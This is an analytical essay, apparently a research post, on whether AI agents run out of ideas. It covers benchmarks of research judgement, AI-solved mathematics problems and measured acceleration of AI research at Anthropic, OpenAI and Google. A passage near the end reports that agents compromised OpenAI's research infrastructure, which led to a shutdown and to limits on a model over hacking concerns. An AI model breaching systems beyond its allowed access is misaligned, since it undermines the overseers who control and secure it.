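Some evidence suggests that language models are poor judges of ideas. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. The survey covered biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, where ideas may be harder to judge than in machine learning. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026) introduces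 a benchmark that the research institute Ai2 released in October to test how well language models judge novelty. Researchers could use such a benchmark to measure a judge's error rate before relying on its count.

Evans's survey also gives evidence on how much a second agent can add. Reasoning models produced a wider range of ideas than models that answered without a reasoning stage, whose ideas were similar. No model proposed unprompted that an effect might not exist, while scientists did so more freely.

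### How far known recipes go

*PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much agents can achieve by combining known techniques. It gives an agent a model that has only been pre-trained, and ten hours on one processor to improve the model's score on a given test. The agent may look up any published method and gather its own data. The best agent's models scored 27.9% on average, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' developers.

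The comparison is unfair to both sides. The developers had far more than the agents' ten hours on one processor, but they had to make a model good at many things, while each agent could concentrate on one test. The agents still made substantial progress from a low starting point, and someone who needed a decent model for one purpose might not care that nothing in it was new.

### Choosing good experiments

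Kirgis's agents failed largely because of poor judgement about experiments, and newer models seem to have better judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight new research problems. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them, which separates judgement from programming skill. Sherburn also had 24 human experts attempt the problems, at least two on each, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

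The test measured how much computing power a researcher needed to reach a given score. Sherburn estimates that the best expert needed 2.3 times as much as Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

In this test, a model beat the best of the human experts at something researchers often call taste, which is evidence against the idea that agents can't exercise judgement. But the problems were chosen in advance and had a score, so the model, unlike Kirgis's agents, didn't have to decide what was worth studying or what would count as an answer.

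In TasteVal, the multiplier for the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. In the apple-picking model, the multiplier is closer to r_A and the final score to λ. On this reading, agents have recently become much faster at getting results they could almost reach before, while the best results have improved at the old rate. The match isn't exact, because every attempt had a limited budget and a faster researcher gets further before the budget runs out.

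### METR's tasks that need judgement

METR's capability update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two tasks without an automatic check. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true only if a design can pass METR's bar without being good enough for METR to use.

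The improvement over the year matters more for the apple-picking model than the exact rating. It suggests that judgement improves as models do, which fits the view that each generation can reach more ideas, rather than the view that some ideas can only come from people. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, and a rating that crosses a bar can't show whether progress is speeding up.

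### Would people have done better?

TasteVal and METR's philosophy task both compared models with people doing the same work, but neither tested whether models could invent a new method. The tests of invention had no people working under the same conditions as the agents, so even if their results are correct, they may not show a difference between agents and people.

There are also few direct comparisons. InnovationEval used one hidden method, and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark of 25 machine-learning challenges, for which agents develop their own experiments within 12 hours, and reports that all five models tested fell below the target. This makes it less likely that SDPO was just an unlucky choice, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many people would also have missed the target.

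SDPO is also an unusually demanding standard because Epoch AI chose it after it had succeeded. If 20 research groups had set out to improve post-training and one had found SDPO, the other 19 might have achieved 15% of its gain, or nothing, and most would never have published. Nobody knows how many groups tried, but a typical expert with 3,000 processor-hours would probably not have matched SDPO either. This objection works better for Sol's 15% than for the inflated write-ups, which a competent researcher should have avoided whatever the result.

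The results also depend on what counts as new. SDPO combined two well-known methods, reinforcement learning and distillation, and a strict judge might have called it a recombination. Many good human papers also combine known methods. Shetty rated a third of the later nanoGPT speedrun records as inventions, far more than 1.2%, but used a different standard on a problem where published techniques were running out.

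The AutoLab tasks could be used to check this with little extra work, because each of the 36 comes with a solution written by an expert. The same judges could assess those solutions without knowing that people had written them. If they called ten of the 36 novel, the agents' three out of 252 would look poor. If they called none novel, the agents' low count would mostly reflect tasks that didn't need new ideas.

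### What a fair comparison would need

For InnovationEval, a fair human baseline would be a group of post-training experts who didn't know about SDPO. They would get the same starting code, processor-hours and access to earlier papers as the agents. Several experts would work separately, and the agents would also get several attempts, so that Epoch AI could compare both the typical and the best results from each group. Graders would rerun each method without knowing who had produced it. A second group of experts would get the SDPO paper and try to reproduce its gain, because without their result we can't tell how badly Fable 5 did with the same help.

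Comparing agents with people on equal budgets would give very different results from comparing them on equal time. Each of Kirgis's agents spent less than $1,500 on its own thinking. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that would pay a person for less than ten hours, and hardly anyone could write a NeurIPS paper in that time. But the agents left money unspent, so a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have made them succeed.

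Such a baseline would be expensive. Hiring one expert to work on the InnovationEval problem for six weeks would cost about $36,000 at the same rate, and hiring ten would cost $360,000, not including processors. TasteVal, which spread 24 experts over eight problems, shows that a smaller version is possible.

The comparison should also cover several budgets, because the apple-picking model predicts that people outperform agents only with larger budgets. If the experts did no better than the agents after six weeks, the low scores on InnovationEval would reflect how hard it is for anyone to invent a good training method on demand.

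## Mathematics: from easy open problems to famous ones

Unlike the tests of invention, open problems in mathematics have a rough human baseline, because people have already tried and failed to solve them. They also test the apple-picking model outside machine learning. Cunningham and Shetty based part of their evidence on Terence Tao's account of AI and the Erdős problems, questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in the 20th century. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists more than a thousand of them on a website and marks each as open or solved.

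### Tao's jumping machines

In early 2026 Tao said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI had helped people solve about fifty of the problems and that some six hundred were still open. For about a month, models had solved some problems entirely by themselves, but this had stopped. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every open problem at once. They had produced minor observations and some solutions already in the literature, but nothing new.

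Nearly all of the fifty problems had attracted little earlier work, and a typical solution combined an obscure technique with a known result. Tao said that in systematic tests, an AI tool solved perhaps 1% or 2% of the problems it tried.

Tao compared the problems to walls in a dark mountain range, some three feet high and some a mile high. AI tools were like machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person, and they had cleared the lowest walls. But they couldn't jump partway up a wall, hold on and jump again. Tao guessed that people would try again after the next big advance in the models, and "a few more will be breached". Cunningham and Shetty quote this guess to illustrate the sudden gains they expect with each new generation of models.

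Scientific American gave a higher count, about 100 problems that AI had helped move to "solved" since October 2025. AI mostly helped by searching the literature for forgotten solutions, which probably explains the difference.

Some of the plateau may have come from how people prompted the models. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two hobbyists in their early twenties, found that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Like the agents that called a mediocre kernel "the practical limit", it could do more than it attempted. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Barreto and Price learned to present problems as easier than they were, and in January they used the model to solve Erdős problem 728.

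### How many problems AI can solve now

Quanta Magazine reported that Bloom's site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in August 2026. The solved count includes all the problems that people solved without AI, and the open count has stayed above Tao's six hundred partly because Bloom kept adding problems. The results of attempts on a whole set of problems are more informative.

| Attempt | Problems tried | Solved |
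|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind with Gemini, January 2026 | 700 | 4 (0.6%) |
| Google DeepMind's best agent, May 2026 | 353 | 9 (2.5%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, before its release | 68 | 2 (2.9%) |
| OpenAI's release of October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 at least partly (9%) |

The problems differ greatly in difficulty from row to row. Tao's figure of 1% or 2% was for a list full of neglected questions, whereas Bloom chose the 68 problems in the third row as the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems still open. The success rate on Bloom's problems is only slightly higher than Tao's figure, but the problems are much harder.

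The later results include some of the most famous problems in mathematics:

- On 20 May, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's 1946 guess about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.
- On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*
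- On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics.
- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spaced.
- On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar (2026), in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, describes spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly.

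The October release is the most useful for judging how routine such results have become. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems were solved in full and another 27% in special cases. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

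### Did newer models simply reach higher?

On one reading, all this is consistent with the apple-picking model. Agents stalled in early 2026, then better AI models arrived and solved more problems. Tao's estimate of "a few more" was far too low, but the apple-picking model doesn't predict how large each gain will be.

The best evidence for this reading is *FrontierMath Erdős*, in which Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 problems. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two.

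Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems, for a total of five. It succeeded in all ten attempts at two of the five, and in four of ten attempts at the other three. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the 63 remaining problems, between two and five on each, and solved none. If each of those attempts had a 2% chance of success, the probability of all 172 failing would be about 3%.

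This closely resembles an agent with a fixed reach. Most problems were either easy for Astra or out of its range, with only a few in between. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test, so roughly eleven times the money produced two and a half times as many solutions. But all three additional problems cost more than $300 to solve, so a researcher who stopped at the original budget would have underestimated Astra's limit.

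The test may also underestimate the models' mathematical ability. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money before it finished translating the argument into Lean, especially if it first had to formalize standard results that Lean's library lacks.

### Is "low-hanging" still the right description?

The other reading is based on the problems themselves. Bloom used to object to treating his list as a test of AI, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He and Adamczewski make an exception for three problems, including unit distance, that were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. They call the solutions to these three a watershed. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that, as a referee, he would have recommended the unit distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

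One of Astra's five solutions settled a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total, such as the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works. Its two successful attempts cost $405 and $1,384.

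Under Cunningham and Shetty's definition, this problem was low-hanging because an agent could solve it, though that strains the ordinary meaning of the term, since people had worked on the problem for most of a century. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes AI as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, which in the model would mean that AI can reach higher than humans.

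As a rough comparison, $220,000 would pay one mathematician for about 1,470 hours, or less than nine months, at METR's rate of $150 an hour. Bloom chose each problem so that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and very few mathematicians could solve five of them in nine months. So if the human and agent curves cross on this set at all, they probably cross above $220,000. By contrast, METR's best agent on the nanoGPT speedrun fell behind people at $3,300.

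The comparison favours the agents, though, because people had already solved the problems that suited them, which removed those problems from the list. *First Proof*, another project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, uses problems that mathematicians had recently solved in their own research but not yet published. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. No system solved the other three, so the mathematicians could still reach some results that those agents missed.

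The apple-picking model may be wrong to give each problem the same height for people and AI, because some problems are hard for people and easy for AI. To disprove the unit distance conjecture, OpenAI's model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this question. Such a problem is hard for people if few of them know both fields well, but a model trained on the literature of both doesn't have that limitation. Tao told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI excels at breadth and human experts at depth.

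### Famous problems and new ideas

Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method, one that everybody had missed.

One of OpenAI's papers in the October release, on the Riemann hypothesis, is a good example. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function, all of which lie in a vertical strip, are exactly on the strip's centre line. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros in any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver. The paper ruled out the outer eighth on each side. Leech and colleagues call the result unprecedented in importance but rate its originality low. The paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

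The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is more generous in *The Mathocalypse*, crediting all 372 results with "clever new ideas". Mathematicians will need time to settle the disagreement, since few have fully understood the proofs. The results show that recombining known methods can achieve much more than the word "shallow" suggests, but not yet that agents can produce the mathematical equivalent of Muon, a new tool that other researchers adopt.

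There are early signs of that too. People improved on the unit distance result within weeks, and within days they had used related techniques on other important problems. Bloom and three colleagues used them to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. In the apple-picking model, agents don't change how fast people make progress, but here an agent's discovery gave people new problems they could solve.

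AI's results also build on one another. In October, OpenAI's model settled whether there is an algorithm that can tell if any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Tao had said in early 2026 that AI could not use one advance to reach the next. The apple-picking model leaves out this kind of progress, because picking one apple doesn't make another easier to reach.

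People have also changed what they work on. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them because "there is no point anymore". If mathematicians like Alon move to questions that agents can't answer, those questions should get answered sooner. The apple-picking model leaves out this effect.

### Who supplied the idea for Navier–Stokes?

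The proof of 8 September looks like the clearest case of agents outdoing people, but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

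If Buckmaster is right, people pointed the agents towards a promising method and the agents carried it out. That would resemble the optimizer speedrun, where agents did much better when they could build on other contestants' proposals. Carrying out the method would still have been remarkable, but the 88 hours would not include the work of choosing it.

Even if OpenAI is right that the agents found the method independently, Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the same approach, so people were capable of finding it too. It isn't clear, though, how much of Buckmaster and Alpöge's idea came from people. In November they released a proof that the equations can blow up without any outside force, and AI had helped heavily with it. Tao (2026) discusses the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

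If all 10,000 agents in the September effort ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for about 100 years between them. In August, The Algorithmic Bridge quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems with Astra "without success . . . (yet)". If the September agents used the same AI model, they succeeded through more effort or better organization, which under the apple-picking model should add little once an agent has stalled. If they used a better AI model, their success is consistent with the apple-picking model.

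It is unclear how much help the agents had with the October papers, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of them. A mathematician produced the Riemann proof with AI, so it doesn't show what agents can do alone. Adamczewski and Bloom's test is smaller but gives better evidence, because they published the harness and gave the models no guidance. It shows that an agent can solve a famous problem without anyone suggesting a method.

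### Patel's case that AI research comes next

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that these results are a preview of AI research. Mathematicians want proofs mainly for the understanding they bring, so they value one new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI laboratories want a training recipe that works and don't much mind whether anyone understands it, so an agent that tries one idea after another should be worth more to them than to mathematicians.

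Patel also thinks the two kinds of work need similar abilities. Agents have done well in mathematics by persisting and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and much of machine learning has advanced the same way. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers had already seen what attention could do.

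The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, but he concedes that progress in mathematics has favoured work that is easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples. Only 78 of the 372 October results were counterexamples, however, so agents' abilities are broader than that concession implies.

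Cindy Wu objected that someone has to define a good measure of progress before an agent can improve it, and that defining the measure is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that laboratories already have such measures, including a model's loss on text it hasn't seen. Others could include how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that real advances tend to improve many measures at once. The transformer, for example, was invented for translation and turned out to be good at much else.

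The answer is weaker for data than for architecture. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training from 2019 to 2026 than better architectures did. Loss on a fixed text is a doubtful guide to which data to train on, because it favours data that resemble the text. Patel replies that the data improved mostly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can develop without expertise in any other field.

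### Proofs are cheap to check

A more serious difficulty for Patel is the cost of failed attempts. In October, OpenAI's model failed on about ten problems for every one it solved at least partly. If a failure costs about as much as a success, each result cost between $1,000 and $11,000, including the failures. That is cheap because Lean proofs cost very little to check. If testing each idea instead required a $1 million training run, each success would cost about $11 million at the same success rate.

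A correct proof also stays correct, whereas a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. This is partly why Cunningham and Shetty expected agents to struggle with pre-training.

However, laboratories don't test every idea at full scale. They can discard most ideas after small experiments, and some of the rest will also work in large models, as Muon did. The objection therefore applies mainly to ideas whose value appears only at scale, and nobody knows how many of the remaining improvements are of that kind.

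The failed attempts to invent training methods are weak evidence that mathematical ability doesn't carry over to AI research. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, the two models that fell far short of SDPO without having seen it, also solved none of the 68 Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra solved some of them, but it had probably memorized SDPO. A fairer test of Patel's argument would ask a model that can solve famous mathematical problems to match a training method published after its training data end, with enough processor time to test its ideas properly.

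## The pace of progress inside AI laboratories

AI companies now publish figures on how fast their own research is moving. Under the apple-picking model, these figures should show a jump in progress from each new agent, which then contributes little more. But a company that keeps replacing its agents gets a series of jumps. Suppose its researchers add 12 points a year to some measure of AI ability, and every three months a new agent adds another 3. Total progress is then 24 points a year, twice what the researchers would achieve alone.

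The pace would stay at 24, though, so the model is compatible with a single doubling. For the pace to keep rising, to 36 or 48, the company would need agents that arrive more often or reach further each time.

### How METR measured the pace at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

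The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that such an index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to put models and benchmarks on one scale. In a simple form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a larger *a* makes scores rise more steeply around that point. The index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

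Analysts look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. The estimates vary a good deal with the method.

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI, since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
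| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall figures that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration came from the scoring.

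METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and progress without it would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before. But the 80% includes everything AI does, from agents working alone to tools that make researchers faster. In the apple-picking model, only the gains from agents working alone are temporary, so METR's figure isn't a direct test of the model.

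### A jump or a faster trend?

Fitting a straight line to scores can also make a jump look like a change of pace. Anthropic's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the trend, which is within the margin of error.

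Suppose Anthropic tested models evenly throughout a year, a jump of 5.8 points came halfway through, and later models kept this gain but otherwise improved at the old rate. A straight line fitted to the year's scores would have a slope of about 22 points, or 1.6 times the old rate. If the line had to start where the earlier one ended, its slope would be about 1.5 times the old rate. One large jump could therefore account for much of the measured acceleration without any lasting change in pace.

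Several people made a version of this argument in the spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Benjamin Todd warned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. The writer Ramez Naam and others questioned the size of the jump. Sceptics also suspected that Anthropic tuned its models more closely to its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate AECI compared with Epoch AI's independent scores. But METR later suggested that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

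METR's assessment weakens the argument about compute. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that public models alone could support a single step at Mythos with otherwise unchanged progress, but thinks the internal models rule this out. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

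Opus 4.7 stayed near the old line, but this is weak evidence either way. Anthropic may have finished most of the work on the model before its researchers had used Mythos for long, in which case any acceleration from Mythos would have appeared in later models.

Even a lasting acceleration could have causes other than AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis of four measures of ability, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit was two straight lines, with a one-off jump and then a steeper slope for reasoning models.

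People developed reasoning models before agents could do much research alone, so a new human idea can nearly double the pace of progress for years. Reasoning models don't fit well into the picture of a tree with a fixed number of apples, because they created much new work for both people and agents. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it includes most of this faster progress, and Anthropic's recent doubling was in addition to it.

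### Did METR find diminishing returns?

According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Lorica gives a narrower summary, saying that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Both statements are consistent with an agent running out of ideas. A laboratory that gives its researchers a better model every month or two may replace each agent before the plateau becomes a problem. Returns could then fall steeply for every agent without falling for the laboratory. In Prime Intellect's long optimizer runs, Fable 5 made about half its total gain on the first day. A company with frequent new models could get similar early gains from each one.

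To see whether this pattern occurs at Anthropic, outsiders would need to know how much each internal model achieved and how soon its contribution declined. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its conclusions depended on it, but could not publish it.

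METR did not have unrestricted access either, according to Lorica, and much of what it saw concerned tasks with clear answers. The redacted material might not have settled the question anyway. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than twofold, leaving out details that appeared in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

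The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already.

### How much of the research does Claude lead?

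In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect helping to assess its own contribution.

Mowshowitz cites Todd's extrapolation of this data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. These dates depend heavily on the assumed curve. If Claude's share rose linearly, by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach half by about February 2027 and 100 percent by early 2028. If it followed an S-shaped curve, as the spread of a new technology often does, and the odds kept growing at the rate seen between February and August, it would have passed half in October 2026.

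AI's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress. An agent could lead most projects because it is cheap to run on routine ones, while the few that people lead still produce the largest gains. Even in the self-improving version of the apple-picking model, AI can do four-fifths of the work in a process that would eventually stop without people.

Still, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain as the same agents doing more of the same work. It suggests that newer AI models could take charge of kinds of projects that older ones could not, which in the apple-picking model means greater reach. If reach is growing that quickly, it matters much less that any one agent plateaus.

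Mowshowitz reads the evidence as a warning and writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. Mowshowitz also notes that the size of the acceleration surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's main estimate is above that range, though its low estimate of 1.1 is below it.

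### What OpenAI's agents do all day

OpenAI publishes more about how its researchers use agents. According to its first study, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), agents at OpenAI worked fewer total hours than its researchers before June. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

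The second study, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), put the median at $2,400 a day in October. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

Agents therefore doubled their success rate in seven months, while the median researcher's use of them quadrupled in about two months. The extra spending wasn't necessarily wasted, since researchers may have given agents harder tasks, run several at once to save time, or moved to more expensive models. But the gap supports Cunningham's point that spending on agents may be a poor guide to their value.

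The average combines very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. These figures don't translate directly into λ, because most tasks in a laboratory aren't attempts to find an improvement. An agent that monitors a training run overnight doesn't discover anything itself, but it frees a researcher to spend the next morning on other work.

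In the apple-picking equations, that sort of help raises r_H, the human rate of discovery. For example, OpenAI's September study reports that attendance at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments fell in 2026, and that one team stopped holding them so that its staff could improve other systems. The time saved should benefit every later experiment.

People still supplied most of the direction. The study divides research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and sorts the text that agents produced into these phases. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of that text in August. Decisions take fewer words than code, so the measure understates any planning that agents did. But researchers also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous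 six months.

The success rates also have weaknesses. For the September figures, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain result. Researchers also chose which tasks to give agents, so they may have avoided those they expected an agent to fail. As they learn what agents are good at, the success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve.

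### Whether more activity means more progress

Researchers at OpenAI wrote more code and ran more experiments as they used more agents. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI warns that such measures are hard to interpret and that overall progress probably "won't keep pace" with them. In November it listed lines of code, experiments and its own version of Epoch's index as research outputs, but only the index measures whether the models got better.

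Thomas Kwa estimated researchers' productivity at Anthropic from an eightfold increase in code. The estimate depends on how the amount of code relates to productivity, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with it. One objection is that every useful piece of code may need a fixed amount of other work, such as thinking of the idea and interpreting the result. If that other work used to take half of a researcher's time, instant coding could at most double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise would then mean that people were writing a lot of code they would previously have considered not worth the trouble.

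If code costs less to write, a company could also test many more ideas but find good ones only slightly more often. Outsiders would see activity grow and gains slow, as in the apple-picking model, but the cause would be a shortage of good ideas to test rather than a limit on what agents could find.

Asking researchers doesn't solve the problem. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the work itself.

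OpenAI's researchers could also have run more experiments without better agents, because the company's supply of computing power had grown a lot since 2025. An accident in the summer gave some idea of how much they wanted that computing power. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on. On 7 August it also restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities.

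In the following week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had been using roughly a quarter of the processors and that total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, which suggests that chips were scarcer than experiments the researchers thought worth trying. More chips alone might therefore have produced some of the faster progress.

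### Google's two accounts

Google's experience appears to differ from Anthropic's. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work but that people remained involved.

The two findings are consistent if the work people still do limits the overall pace. Under the apple-picking model, the same result would mean that Google's agents had found what they could and stopped. The lack of an overall acceleration doesn't favour either explanation.

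By 30 November, Google's account had changed. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, attributed Gemini's recent advances to recursive self-improvement. Agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing future versions of Gemini.

Both accounts may be accurate. Agents can contribute to every new version without making each one arrive faster than the last, as in the apple-picking model when the jumps stay the same size. A company also has different reasons to mention AI's role in an announcement of its achievements than in a safety report, where acceleration is a danger that may call for new safeguards. Only a measurement like METR's, repeated at Google with internal models, could show how much changed between October and November.

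### Why totals hide the jumps

A total can even accelerate when each of its parts grows at a steady rate. Todd points to the revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the total accelerated as Anthropic became a larger part of it. An index of AI ability could also accelerate if it came to depend more on coding and other skills that were already improving fast.

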